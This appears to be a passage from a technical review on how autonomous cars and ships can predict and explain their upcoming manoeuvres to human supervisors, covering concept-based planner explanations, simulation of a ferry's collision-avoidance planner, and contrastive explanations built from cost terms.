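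The system highlighted the relevant readings on the screen and gave the reason in speech, such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" People chose the correct solution more often with this combination. The full request took ten seconds, and people then had up to seven seconds to respond. Shortening the spoken message from a sentence to fragments did not make people faster or more accurate.

This is better evidence for giving reasons than any of the trust ratings, because the reason changed what people decided to do. It shows nothing about timing, since the explanation always came at the same point. The operators also had to find their own solution, whereas a supervisor judges one the system has already chosen.

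Research on passengers still focuses on attitudes. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a study of the timing and delivery of explanations in highly automated cars. Explanations that adapted to the level of risk were more effective when passengers had too much information to process, and they increased trust and perceived safety. The paper itself argues that researchers should evaluate explanations for their effect on safety.

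### The case for explaining the current action

Explaining what a car is doing now can help people predict what it will do later. The best evidence comes from the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, which Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026. CW-Net explains the decisions of a planner, the software that chooses the car's path. This planner is a neural network, and people can't read its internal calculations directly.

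MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how the method works:

1. The planner condenses data from the car's cameras and laser sensors into an internal summary of the scene.
2. CW-Net, which sits in the middle of the planner, translates this summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner uses those concepts to choose the car's path.
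4. The system outputs the concepts in real time, together with the path.

The third step makes CW-Net different from software that watches a car and writes a plausible reason for its behaviour. In CW-Net the concepts help to produce the decision, so the explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives factors that really led to the action. Concepts added only as labels could be wrong about why the car braked. Tomov (2026), a senior author of the CW-Net paper who works at Motional, makes the stronger claim in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the final stage acts only on these concepts.

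The team trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes with labelled concepts. They also trained it to imitate the decisions of existing planners, so that adding the explanations would not make the car drive worse. In a benchmark against leading driving algorithms, the difference in driving ability was less than 1%.

An explanation can be faithful to the planner's decision and still describe the road incorrectly. On a test drive, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver, who sat behind the wheel and could take over, assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist, and this explanation was useful because it revealed the planner's mistake.

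The case with a cyclist was more dangerous. The car kept stopping as it approached the cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably concluded that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The concepts on the display showed that the planner had not. It had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. After seeing this, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

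The driver could not have discovered either problem by watching the car, because it stopped each time, as it would have if the driver's theory had been right. The explanations corrected the driver's mental model of the car, which changed what the driver expected it to do next. Endsley thought explanations would help mostly in this way.

The tests took place on a private track, and Tomov says the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. In larger online studies, non-experts saw real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved their predictions of the car's behavior, but does not give the size of the improvement.

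People's predictions of what the car will do are a better test of an explanation than their trust in the car, because predictions can be checked against what it does. But someone may correctly predict that the car will drive towards a cyclist and still take over too late, so accurate prediction doesn't ensure good supervision. The safety driver's greater caution is a change in behaviour, but the evidence for it comes from a few arranged situations with an experimental planner that had known gaps.

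Explaining the current action has practical advantages too. The system does not have to forecast anything, so another driver's unexpected move cannot make its explanation wrong. The supervisor can also check the explanation against the scene outside, and can see that "Approaching stopped vehicle" is wrong if the road ahead is empty. A claim about where a cargo ship will be in five minutes is not easy to check.

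The main disadvantage is that what the supervisor learns from one action can only help with later ones. The safety driver could use the discovery about the cyclist because the car met a cyclist again. An officer whose ferry crosses the same fjord every day may see similar encounters often enough to learn from them. But if a dangerous situation happens only once, an explanation during the action may come too late, and earlier explanations may not have prepared the officer for it.

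The difference between explaining now and explaining ahead is also smaller in CW-Net than it first appears, because the planner's path covers the near future. A driver might see "approaching stopped vehicle" before feeling the brakes, though probably not long before. Advance explanations could also build mental models, because the supervisor would see whether each one came true. The reported results support showing people the planner's concepts, but do not indicate the best time to show them.

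### A fairer comparison

To settle the question, researchers would need to show people the same events with the same explanations, given to some before the action, to others as it begins and to others afterwards. Two more groups would get advance notice without a reason, one through a bare alert and the other through an announcement of the action. Without those two groups, researchers could mistake a benefit of early notice for a benefit of early explanation.

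The system would sometimes have to propose a bad action, and the supervisor would have to be able to refuse it or take over. The ferry's software, for example, might propose a turn towards a small boat that it had failed to detect but the officer could see from the window. The researchers would then count how many bad turns people stopped and how many good ones they interrupted.

Researchers would also need a measure of success that is fair to all three timings. If they counted only the actions that people stopped before they began, explanations given during or after the action could not succeed. The smallest distance between the two ships would be a fairer measure, because an officer who understands a bad turn halfway through may still correct it. Later explanations may also teach people about the system, so a final round without explanations could test how well people predict it and how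 they respond to it.

Experiments should also include advance explanations that turn out to be wrong. The Michigan and DFKI experiments used scripted events, so the car's explanations of future events were as reliable as its explanations of past ones. A real system would sometimes announce a turn that it then did not make. An experiment with perfect forecasts would favour early explanations, and their advantage might shrink or disappear if the forecasts were realistic.

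Such a study would have to be larger than most of those above. Suppose people refuse a bad action 60% of the time with one timing and 80% with another, and each person faces one bad action. The number needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.2]}{(0.8 - 0.6)^2} \approx 78$$

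Five groups would therefore need about 390 people. Showing each person several bad actions could reduce that number, but people who have just caught one mistake will look hard for the next, unlike an officer who has approved sensible turns for months.

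## How can simulation find a decision before it is made?

Some collision avoidance systems simulate each manoeuvre before choosing it. Software can predict such a system's next decision by moving a simulated copy of the scene forward in time and running the same planner there. Jose and colleagues did this with a widely used planner from *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016).

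### How the planner chooses

The planner uses model predictive control. It uses a model to predict the results of several possible actions, starts carrying out the best one, and repeats the process a few seconds later with new measurements. This is also called receding-horizon planning because the end of the prediction moves forward each time the system plans.

On the ferry, an ordinary autopilot would follow a route of straight lines at a set speed. The planner can change the autopilot's commands in two ways:

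- It can add a course offset of between 90 degrees to port and 90 degrees to starboard, in steps of 15 degrees. Counting zero, that makes 13 options.
- It can set the propulsion to normal, slow forward, stop or full reverse, which makes 4 options.

The combinations give 13 × 4 = 52 behaviours. One of them leaves the autopilot alone, and the other 51 are evasive manoeuvres.

The planner simulates the ship's path under each behaviour. In the model, the ship can move forwards, slide sideways and turn, but not roll, pitch or heave. The model calculates the ship's motion from its thrust, rudder and inertia, the water resistance, and the wind and current. It also includes the autopilot and steering gear, so a heavy ship should turn as slowly in the simulation as at sea.

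For other vessels, the planner assumes a constant course and speed. If a vessel was at position $p$ with velocity $v$ at the last observation, time $\tau$, its predicted position at a later time $t$ is

$$\hat{p}(t) = p + v\,(t - \tau)$$

The planner then scores each behaviour $k$, and a lower score is better:

$$H_k = \max_i \max_t \left[ C_i(t)\,R_i(t) + \kappa_i\,\mu_i(t) \right] + f_k + g_k$$

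The index $i$ runs over the other vessels and $t$ over the moments up to the prediction horizon. $C$ is the severity of a collision, which grows with the square of the vessels' relative speed. $R$ is the risk, which is zero while the vessels are a safe distance apart and rises steeply as they get closer. $\mu$ is 1 if the behaviour breaks the collision regulations for head-on or crossing encounters and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa$ sets the weight given to a violation. The term $f$ penalises leaving the planned course and speed or changing the previous command, and $g$ penalises running aground.

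The formula takes a maximum, so the worst moment with a single vessel determines the whole collision part of the score, and twenty other vessels at safe distances add nothing to it.

The planner sends the behaviour with the lowest score to the autopilot, then repeats the process about five seconds later. Conventional model predictive control searches a continuous range of actions and may choose one that is better only than its close neighbours. Trying all 52 behaviours always finds the best of the 52 and takes a known amount of computation. It also makes the planner easier to predict, because the same inputs always lead to the same choice.

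### Running the planner in a simulated future

Jose and colleagues put this planner inside a second, outer simulation. The procedure amounts to this:

1. Copy the present state of the ownship, the other vessels and the planner. Set the simulated time to zero.
2. Run the planner on the copy.
3. If the chosen behaviour departs from the autopilot's course or speed, stop. The simulated time is the decision point, and the behaviour is the one to explain.
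4. If the simulated time has reached the limit, stop. There is nothing to explain yet.
5. Move the ownship forward five seconds under the chosen behaviour, and move the other vessels along their predicted paths.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the ferry and the cargo ship are approaching each other at 10 metres per second and will pass in five minutes, and the planner simulates the next four minutes. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between them in those four minutes if the ferry holds its course. Holding course scores $(400/d)^4$ if $d$ is below 400 metres, and zero otherwise. This is the distance part of the risk term that Johansen and colleagues use, without the factors that barely change in this example. Turning 15 degrees to starboard always scores 2,000, mostly for leaving the route. The figures are imaginary, and the table shows five of the thirteen passes.

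| Simulated time | End of the planner's view | Smallest distance in view | Score for holding course | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 min 0 s | 602 m | 0 | Hold course |
| 30 s | 4 min 30 s | 304 m | 3 | Hold course |
| 50 s | 4 min 50 s | 112 m | 164 | Hold course |
| 55 s | 4 min 55 s | 71 m | 1,024 | Hold course |
| 60 s | 5 min 0 s | 50 m | 4,096 | Turn to starboard |

At 55 simulated seconds, turning still has a higher penalty than holding course. Five seconds later, the planner's forecast includes the moment when the ships pass, and holding course has twice the penalty of turning. The search stops there. Almost no time has passed on the real bridge, so the officer has about a minute before the turn. The software also has the penalties for the rejected behaviours at the decision point and can compare them to find a reason for the turn.

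The time limit in step 4 affects how early the officer can get the message. If the software repeats the search every few seconds with a limit of sixty seconds, it cannot find the ferry's turn until sixty seconds before it is due. A longer limit would give the officer more time, but the search would depend on predicting the cargo ship's movements further ahead. Jose and colleagues give no figure for their limit, and their participants watched videos that began some time before each manoeuvre.

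### What the trigger leaves out

The search stops when the planner first chooses to depart from the autopilot's course or speed. Until then the planner chooses to hold course, so each pass moves the ferry further along its route. This trigger suits a ship that is following its route and will have to make one turn.

This trigger is less suitable once the ship has begun to manoeuvre. If the ferry is already 15 degrees off its route, the planner's choice differs from the autopilot's course on the first pass, whether or not anything new is about to happen. Detecting a second turn from 15 degrees to 45, or a return to the route, would need a different trigger, such as any change from the current behaviour.

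The trigger also misses decisions to do nothing. If the planner will hold course while another vessel approaches, the search reaches its time limit without finding anything to explain, even though the officer may be expecting a turn. In the earlier test-track study of supervised cars, the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act. A second trigger for close encounters in which the planner keeps its course could catch these cases, but it would produce more messages.

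### Why the current plan is not a forecast

An officer who used the planner's current plan as a forecast would not expect the ferry to turn, although reading the plan would be much simpler than running the planner thirteen times. At 0 seconds, the plan is to hold course for the next four minutes, but the ferry will turn in one minute.

The plan is misleading partly because the planner, in its basic form, considers only 52 behaviours, each of which starts immediately and stays the same up to the prediction horizon. A turn that begins in one minute isn't among them, so the planner can only choose between turning now and not turning. It chooses not to turn, and repeats that choice every five seconds until it rates turning as the better option.

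The other cause is that the planner's prediction horizon moves. In a simulation with several ships crossing from port, Johansen and colleagues found that some ships came within the horizon before others. The planner's early decisions did not account for the later ships and were not the best available. Even when the whole encounter is within the horizon, the planner may delay a turn because it gives distant risks less weight than near ones.

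A planner could include one later change of behaviour before the horizon, which would raise the number of combinations from 52 to 52², or 2,704. *Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control with Different Numbers of Decision Steps* (2022) compared planners of this kind with the single-step version in simulation. The extra steps led to only minor improvements in very few scenarios. But according to the study, showing several planned steps can improve situation awareness, so the extra steps may help a supervisor more than they improve the ship's behaviour.

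Even a plan with several steps would not determine what the ship will do. The ferry's four-minute prediction at 0 seconds ends before the ships pass, so there would still be no reason for a planner with 2,704 options to include a turn. The planner would also replace its plan five seconds later.

Still, plans are sometimes good forecasts. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained software agents by trial and error to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained a separate predictor to forecast each agent's next five moves, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right.

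One agent, MuZero, plans by searching through possible sequences of moves. The predictor was right 40% of the time when it had only the present position and move, and 87% when it also had the agent's plan. MuZero replans at every move and could have changed its plans, but it usually followed them. Its plans can also contain a different move at each step, whereas the ferry's planner commits to a single behaviour. The result is therefore encouraging for reading plans like MuZero's, but not for reading the ferry's.

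The researchers also tried forward simulation, on two agents that had no explicit plans to read. They ran each agent in a learned model of the puzzle and gave the simulated moves to the predictor. These forecasts were even better than the ones from plans. But the researchers never tried both methods on the same agent, so some of the difference may come from the agents.

When Chung and colleagues deliberately made the model of the puzzle worse, simulation-based forecasts of the agent's moves generally lost more accuracy than plan-based ones. An agent in a bad simulation may meet positions unlike any in its training and then behave as it never would in the real puzzle. There was no clear difference of this kind between the two methods in forecasts of whether the agent would step on a particular square.

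### What the simulation needs

The outer simulation needs a copy of the planner that makes the same choices as the original. The copy needs the 52 behaviours, the scoring formula and the command now in force, because the score also depends on the previous command. It has to update that command on every pass. If the company changes the weights in the real planner but not in the copy, the officer will get explanations for turns the ferry doesn't make and no warning of some turns it does make.

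Without a copy of the system, software can only guess its decisions by learning from what the system has done in similar situations. The 40% figure for MuZero gives some idea of how well this works, although a puzzle is very different from a ship, and the figure depends on how much training data the predictor had.

The simulation also needs a model of the surroundings so that it can give the planner the inputs it would receive in the real future. This is fairly easy for a ship's planner, which takes in a short list of positions and velocities that the software can calculate. For a car that steers directly from camera images, the simulation would have to predict those images, and Chung and colleagues warn that their simulation method may not suit such cases.

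If the model of the surroundings is wrong, the planner can choose correctly for a situation that never happens. Johansen and colleagues tested their planner among vessels that changed course and speed at random. In one run, the ship turned to port, then turned back to starboard when another vessel began to head across its new path. A search run before that vessel moved might have found the turn to port, but not the turn back. The real planner adjusts to such changes because it gets new measurements every five seconds, while the simulated one has only the measurements from the start.

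The tests by Jose and colleagues avoided this difficulty. The other vessels kept to straight lines and never took avoiding action. The ownship was a highly manoeuvrable eight-metre boat, and its model described motion without forces, which is a bigger simplification for a heavy ship. The tests show that the search can run and produce an explanation, but they are too easy to show how often it would find the right turn in real traffic.

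Ships could also share their planned routes. *Collaborative Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships Using Informed Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control* (2022) adapts the planner to use these routes instead of relying only on other ships' observed position and velocity. The outer simulation could use the same routes. If the cargo ship had announced a turn, the officer might then not receive a message about a manoeuvre the ferry would not need.

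The simulation must look further ahead than the search or the planner does alone. To find a turn one minute away with a planner that looks four minutes ahead, the software has to predict the cargo ship's position five minutes from now. Chung and colleagues had the same problem with agents that plan. Simulating such an agent for five moves would have required a model that was accurate for ten, so they simulated only the agents that did not plan in this way.

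Finally, the simulation has to run much faster than real time. In each pass, the ferry's planner simulates 52 voyages of four minutes, or about three and a half hours of sailing. The thirteen passes in the example add up to 45 hours. With one calculation per simulated second, that is about 160,000 steps, which a modern computer should handle easily if the ship model is simple. A detailed model, a longer time limit or 2,704 behaviours would require much more computation. The computer can simulate the 52 voyages of one pass in parallel, but it has to do the passes in order because each starts where the last one ended.

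A slow search leaves the supervisor less time. If it takes ten seconds, the officer has fifty seconds left instead of sixty. If it takes more than sixty, the ferry will turn before the explanation appears.

### Predictor displays

Engineers ran models faster than real time for human operators long before autonomous ships existed. *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems* (Warner, 1969), a report for NASA, traces the technique to work by Ziebolz and Paynter in 1953. A computer repeatedly copies a vehicle's state into a fast model, runs it ahead and shows the operator the result.

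*Control circuit*, a US patent filed in 1958, describes an electrical version. In one example, a gauge shows that the depth error is 5 feet now and will be 25 feet in seven seconds if the operator does nothing. In another, a circuit running a hundred times faster than a hoist predicts the height at which the load would come to rest if the operator stopped it now. The patent contrasts such displays with instruments that display only commands, which leave the operator "operating blind".

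The simplest predictor display assumes that the operator will keep the controls where they are. Warner warned that a one-minute prediction with fixed controls is unrealistic and may mislead if the next minute will require many control changes. Extrapolating the ferry's current plan has the same fault, because it assumes a fixed command even though there will be a new decision every five seconds.

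For vehicles under automatic control, Warner described "supervisory prediction", in which the fast simulation includes a model of the automatic controller and the human acts as a monitor. The ferry uses essentially the same arrangement 57 years later. The newer work adds a way to detect the next decision and gives a reason for it.

In Warner's own experiment, people controlled a simulated object by hand and tried to bring it to a target in the shortest possible time. Those who had a predictor display timed their control changes about equally well in all conditions. Without one, people generally did worse the further ahead they had to predict in their heads. This supports giving predictions to people at the controls, but not necessarily to supervisors, since the experiment did not test supervisory prediction.

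### Rehearsing an agent's reasoning

When an autonomous system chooses its actions with explicit rules instead of scores, software can rehearse a decision without simulating any movement. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes this for its nuclear inspection rover.

The rover's agent has beliefs about its surroundings, such as the position of a storage drum, and a set of plans with conditions for using them. When an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint, a separate component, the explainer, finds the plan for going there and makes the agent reason about it as if it were a real instruction. One condition fails because the waypoint is closer to a drum than the rover may go, and the explainer gives that failed condition as the answer.

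The simulation needs no forecast because the agent reasons from its present beliefs. Unlike a prediction about a cargo ship, its answer does not become less reliable with time. The method requires an agent whose reasoning can be started on demand, so most agents would probably have to be modified. The paper describes a design that had not yet been built.

The rehearsal also addresses a different question from the officer's, because the inspector supplies the action and the agent checks whether its rules allow it. The search finds the ferry's turn without anyone supplying it. An officer who relied on rehearsal would have to think of the right question first, and nobody may think to ask about the decisions that most need explaining.

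The two methods could work together. The ferry's software could predict where both ships will be in a minute, give those positions to a rule-based agent as beliefs, and let the agent decide what to do. The reason for its decision would come directly from the rules it applied, but the prediction could still be wrong.

For rule-based agents written in some agent languages, a program called a model checker can also examine the agent's code before anyone uses it and prove that the agent's decisions always satisfy a given property, such as never choosing a waypoint too close to a drum. The supervisor would then know that every future decision will satisfy that property, but not which decision the agent will make next.

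### Explanations prepared at design time

Engineers can also write the explanations before the system is switched on. Grundt, Saxena and colleagues (2025) do this for automated cars in *Context-aware, Ante-hoc Explanations of Driving Behaviour*.

Experts describe a set of traffic situations in diagrams that have an exact logical meaning. For each situation, they list the manoeuvres the car may ("expectable") and may not ("unexpectable") make. While the car drives, a monitor compares the sensor data with these descriptions. When one fits, the car displays the prepared explanation.

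The researchers tried this on a simulated car overtaking a slow van in four phases. These were the first two:

| Situation | Expectable | Unexpectable |
|---|---|---|
| Van more than 25 m ahead, left lane free | Overtake on the left, or slow down and stay behind | Overtake on the right |
| Van at most 25 m ahead, left lane free | Overtake on the left | Overtake on the right |

The monitors detected each situation within a millisecond. They do not need a copy of the driving software or a forecast, so the method could work with a neural network whose reasoning nobody can interpret.

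The drawback is that the explanation covers only what the car is allowed to do, not what it is about to do. In the first situation, the car may overtake or stay behind, and the passenger has to wait to find out which. On the ferry, a prepared explanation might be "Head-on encounter: expect a turn to starboard, not to port". The officer would learn which turns to distrust, but not that a turn is coming in sixty seconds or how far it will take the ferry from the cargo ship.

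The timing is not designed for a supervisor either. Grundt and colleagues consider their explanations to be given in advance because each appears as soon as its situation begins, and every situation lasted more than two seconds. The average driver needs more than two seconds to take over a car. The researchers leave it to others to determine the best display time, and they did not test the explanations on people.

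Prepared explanations also depend on how carefully the experts write them. The paper's formulas reverse the 25-metre condition in both situations above, so a monitor that followed them literally would show the explanation for a distant van when the van was close. This is probably a slip in the paper, since the monitors in the demonstration recognised the right phases, but the mistake is easy to make and a passenger could not detect it.

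Real traffic also includes situations that nobody described. When one occurs, no monitor responds, and the car has no explanation to show. Grundt and colleagues suggest treating the lack of a response as a signal to record data or switch to a safe fallback. It could also be a useful warning for a supervisor, as long as the display makes clear that the situation is unfamiliar rather than uneventful.

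The method assumes somebody has already worked out which manoeuvres belong to which situations. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) proposes extracting this knowledge from the formal models that engineers use to specify and check a system. In its example, a car may enter a crossing only if its path is free and it has the highest priority. The car's priority rises the longer it waits.

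The formal model consists of states and transitions between them, each with conditions and an action. The extraction links each action to its conditions, so "the car entered the crossing" is traced to "its path was free and it had the highest priority". Engineers then remove details that a particular user doesn't need and add knowledge that the model lacks, such as the traffic rule behind a number. Schwammberger and Klös described the process but did not implement it.

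They also allow for explanation models that can be run ahead to answer questions such as when a manoeuvre will be possible again. For the car at the crossing, the answer depends on when the other cars arrive, how long they have waited and how quickly they clear the road. A model prepared at design time cannot contain this information, so the car would have to predict the traffic, as the ferry has to predict the cargo ship's movements.

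## How is the reason for the predicted decision worked out?

To work out the reason for the ferry's turn from the planner's scores, the software has to compare the turn with another action the ferry could have taken.

The question "Why will the ferry turn?" has too many answers unless it includes a comparison. The turn depends on the cargo ship's course, the ferry's speed, the collision regulations, the planner's settings and a working rudder. Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions mean "Why this rather than that?", and that the answer depends on the alternative. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the failure to store enough food may explain why the famine is in India rather than in another country.

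For Lipton, a contrastive explanation gives a cause that made the difference between what happened (the fact) and the alternative (the foil). For example, an invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went there rather than to Oxford, but only if Oxford did not invite him too.

Philosophers disagree about whether all scientific explanations have this form, according to Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*. But the ferry's officer has a practical reason to ask a contrastive question, because refusing the turn means doing something else. According to Jose and colleagues, a 2019 review by Tim Miller found that people typically ask such questions about complex events.

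Contrastive answers are also shorter. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with better coffee is out of her office. The answer to "Why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two parts: the agent's own card was available, and the agent prefers to use it. In a test with people, Winikoff found some evidence that they preferred contrastive answers. But explanations had no clear benefit overall, and a full explanation was sometimes worse than none.

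### Choosing the foils

Jose and colleagues compare the chosen trajectory with two foils. One is the original route at the autopilot's course and speed. The other is the cheapest trajectory that has a particular trait:

| Trait | Trajectories that qualify |
|---|---|
| Reduced speed | Slower than the chosen one |
| Port turn | Any turn to port |
| Starboard turn | Any turn to starboard |
| Closer to the original route | A smaller change of course than the chosen one |
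| Farther from the original route | A larger change of course than the chosen one |

The foil is the behaviour of its kind that the planner ranks best, which makes the comparison fairer. The ferry's planner has 24 behaviours that include a turn to port, and one of them is a 90-degree turn in full reverse. Almost any manoeuvre would look sensible next to that, so the foil is the port turn the planner would choose if it had to turn to port.

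The researchers, not the program, chose a trait for each traffic situation, looking for alternatives that a seafarer would likely think of.

### From scores to a sentence

The method needs a total cost that is a sum of parts, each of which stands for an objective that people can understand:

$$\phi(S,\tau) = \sum_{f \in F} f(S,\tau)$$

Here $S$ is the situation, $\tau$ is a trajectory and $F$ is the set of cost parts. The planner in the study has seven parts, which cover collision risk, the collision regulations, transitions between manoeuvres, departures from the autopilot's speed and course, and changes from the previous speed and course.

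Let $\tau^*$ be the fact and $\tau'$ a foil. The program first keeps the parts on which the fact is cheaper:

$$F_{\text{exp}} = \{\, f \in F : f(S,\tau^*) < f(S,\tau') \,\}$$

It then picks the part with the largest improvement:

$$f_{\text{exp}} = \arg\max_{f \in F_{\text{exp}}} \left[ f(S,\tau') - f(S,\tau^*) \right]$$

The planner chose the trajectory with the lowest total, so that trajectory must score lower than the alternative on at least one part, unless their totals are equal. The program will therefore almost always find a reason.

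An officer can't interpret a cost of 4,096, so the program replaces it with a measure that seafarers use. For collision risk, this is the distance at the closest point of approach, where the two vessels are nearest each other on their predicted paths. For the regulations, it is the rule number, and for speed and course, it is the size of the change. Some parts of the cost, such as transition costs, are harder to translate because they concern engineers more than navigators. *MPC-based Collision Avoidance Strategy for Existing Marine Vessel Guidance Systems* (2018) uses transition costs so that the planner can work without an accurate model of the ship's guidance system.

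The ferry's decision point might look like this, with invented costs and only four parts:

| Cost part | Starboard turn (fact) | Original route (foil) | Port turn (foil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 0 | 4,096 | 16 |
| Breaking the regulations | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Leaving the planned course | 1,500 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Changing the previous command | 500 | 0 | 600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 4,096 | 5,416 |
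| Closest distance | 400 m | 50 m | 200 m |

Compared with the original route, the starboard turn is cheaper only on collision risk, so that becomes the reason. Compared with the port turn it is cheaper on all four parts, by 16, 3,000, 300 and 100, and the program picks the regulations. The officer would read:

> This ship will turn 15° to starboard in 60 seconds. It will pass the cargo ship at 400 m, instead of 50 m on the original route. A turn to port would break Rule 14 (head-on encounters).

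The port turn passes at 200 metres instead of 400, which makes a difference of only 16 points in the planner's scoring because the risk rises with the fourth power of closeness. An officer might nevertheless think that the closer pass is the turn's main fault.

### When there is more than one reason

Lipton notes that a fact and its foil rarely differ in only one way, and leaves open how to explain the fact when several differences work together or against each other. Citing only the largest difference is simple but can mislead.

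Even without the 3,000 points for breaking Rule 14, the port turn would still have 2,416 penalty points, and the ferry would still turn to starboard. The message gives the largest difference between the two turns, but the choice didn't depend on it. An officer who agreed by radio with the cargo ship to pass on the other side might wrongly expect the ferry to turn to port.

In other cases, one reason is not enough. A manoeuvre might be better than its foil by 800 points on collision risk and 700 on the regulations, but worse by 1,000 on leaving the route. Neither advantage alone would outweigh the detour, so a message that mentioned only collision risk would omit the advantage on the regulations, without which the planner would have chosen differently.

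The explanation would also omit the detour, because $F_{\text{exp}}$ contains only the parts on which the fact scores better than the foil. It therefore gives only the advantages of the proposed manoeuvre, never those of the foil. The display in the study partly makes up for this by listing the course and speed of all three trajectories, which lets an officer see a detour but not a broken rule.

The software could instead list the advantages, largest first, until together they outweigh the disadvantages, and then state the largest disadvantage. In the imaginary case, it would give two reasons and then mention the detour. For the ferry's original route, it would still give only one reason, followed by the disadvantage of leaving the route. The longer message would take up more of the officer's sixty seconds.

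A more thorough approach is to change the scene and run the simulation again. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) does this for crashes of a simulated car on a track full of obstacles. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that still causes the same crash when all the others are removed. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal prevents that crash.

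In one scene, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to cause the crash, but so were 1, 5 and 6. The crash therefore still happened when obstacle 3 alone was removed, but not when 1 and 3 were both removed.

The same can happen at sea. Suppose a tanker is following the cargo ship, and the ferry's original route would pass within 55 metres of the tanker. The tanker alone would give that route a collision risk of about 2,800, which is still more than the cost of turning. The message would name only the cargo ship, which has the higher score. An officer who persuaded the cargo ship to move away would be surprised when the ferry still turned to avoid the tanker.

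Yaacov and colleagues needed between 52 and 2,305 simulation runs to find a necessary explanation, depending on the track and the number of obstacles (15 to 19). For a ferry with five vessels nearby, there are only 32 combinations to try. The researchers designed the method to analyse failures, but software could also apply it to a predicted turn if it can finish in time. The method also works without access to the system's costs.

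### Are the cost parts really separate?

The method assumes that the costs are summed, but the 2016 formula of Johansen and colleagues is only partly a sum. It adds the collision risk and the rule penalty for each vessel at each moment, then takes the largest result. Jose and colleagues treat collision risk and the regulations as two separate costs but do not explain how they separated them.

Collision risk and rule penalties can be combined in at least two ways. If the original route has a collision risk of 3,100 with a trawler, and separately breaks a rule in an encounter with the cargo ship for a penalty of 3,000, the 2016 formula gives 3,100, the larger of the two. If engineers instead take one maximum for risk and another for rules, and add them, the total is 6,100. The parts now add up to the total, but this is a different planner that may choose different manoeuvres, so its explanations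 are faithful only if the ship uses it too.

Alternatively, the software can keep the 2016 formula and read off both parts at the worst moment. The total is then correct, but the parts are 3,100 for collision risk and zero for the regulations, so no explanation based on them can include the broken rule.

*On Collision Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships Using Scenario-Based MPC* (Tengesdal, Brekke and Johansen, 2020) uses an intermediate version. For each vessel, the planner sums the collision cost over time, then adds the largest rule penalty. This separates risk from rules, but the planner still takes the maximum over vessels, so only the vessel with the highest total affects the result.

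Translating a cost into a measure can also lose information. The collision cost depends on the vessels' relative speed as well as their distance. If they approach at 8 metres per second instead of 10 and pass equally close, the severity falls by 36%. The program would describe that improvement as a change in distance, although the distance would be the same.

### Reasons that depend on the settings

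Engineers choose how much each cost part counts, so they influence which reason the officer sees. If they cut the ferry's penalty for breaking a rule from 3,000 to 200, the port turn's total cost would be 2,616, and the ferry would still turn to starboard. But the largest difference between the two turns would be the 300 points for leaving the planned course. That part is measured by the size of the turn, so the message would show the officer the same figure, 15 degrees, for both turns.

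Those 300 points exist because the planner penalises port turns more than starboard turns, which Johansen and colleagues recommend as a way to comply with the regulations. The regulations would still be the reason for the difference, but the explanation would attribute it to the course.

Tengesdal and colleagues publish their planner's settings, which they based partly on trial and error. The penalty for breaking a rule is 10. The penalty for stopping a ship that is moving at normal speed is 17, of which 9 is for the lower speed and 8 is for the change of command. If both actions avoid a collision, the planner will break a rule by turning to port rather than stop, as long as the penalties for changing course total less than 7. The method of Jose and colleagues would then give "keeps normal speed" as the reason for not stopping. It would leave out the broken rule, because stopping does better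 on that part of the total penalty.

In one of Johansen and colleagues' simulations, the ship turned sharply to port when three vessels moved to cut across its path. The researchers say it turned rather than stopped because the planner's settings favoured keeping up speed. They call the choice of settings "critically important" and note that it has economic, ethical and legal aspects beyond the regulations.

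An explanation does not always need to go that deep. Lipton's earlier paper, *Contrastive Explanation*, argues that a cause can explain something without itself being explained. An officer can accept "400 metres instead of 50" without knowing why the planner's safe distance is 400. But if the choice depends mostly on how the engineers balanced speed against the regulations, the officer may need to know that balance to judge the choice.

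### The question the officer had in mind

An explanation can be correct and still answer the wrong question. Suppose the officer wonders why the ferry doesn't slow down. Both ships are travelling at 5 metres per second, and at the decision point they are 2,400 metres apart. If the ferry slows to 3 metres per second, they will still be about 480 metres apart when the planner's four-minute forecast ends. Because that is more than 400 metres, slowing down has no collision risk in the planner's scoring, even though the ships would pass 50 metres apart a minute later.

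The planner would reject this option only because of the penalties for changing speed. The officer would read that the turn "keeps normal speed" and could reasonably conclude that slowing down would have been just as safe.

A supervisor might also ask, "Why turn in a minute, and not now?" The planner has no foil for this question, because all its behaviours start immediately. The search still contains the answer, which is that the planner's forecast is too short to include the moment when the ships pass until the decision point. The timing of the turn therefore reflects the length of the forecast, and is little evidence of when it would be best to turn.

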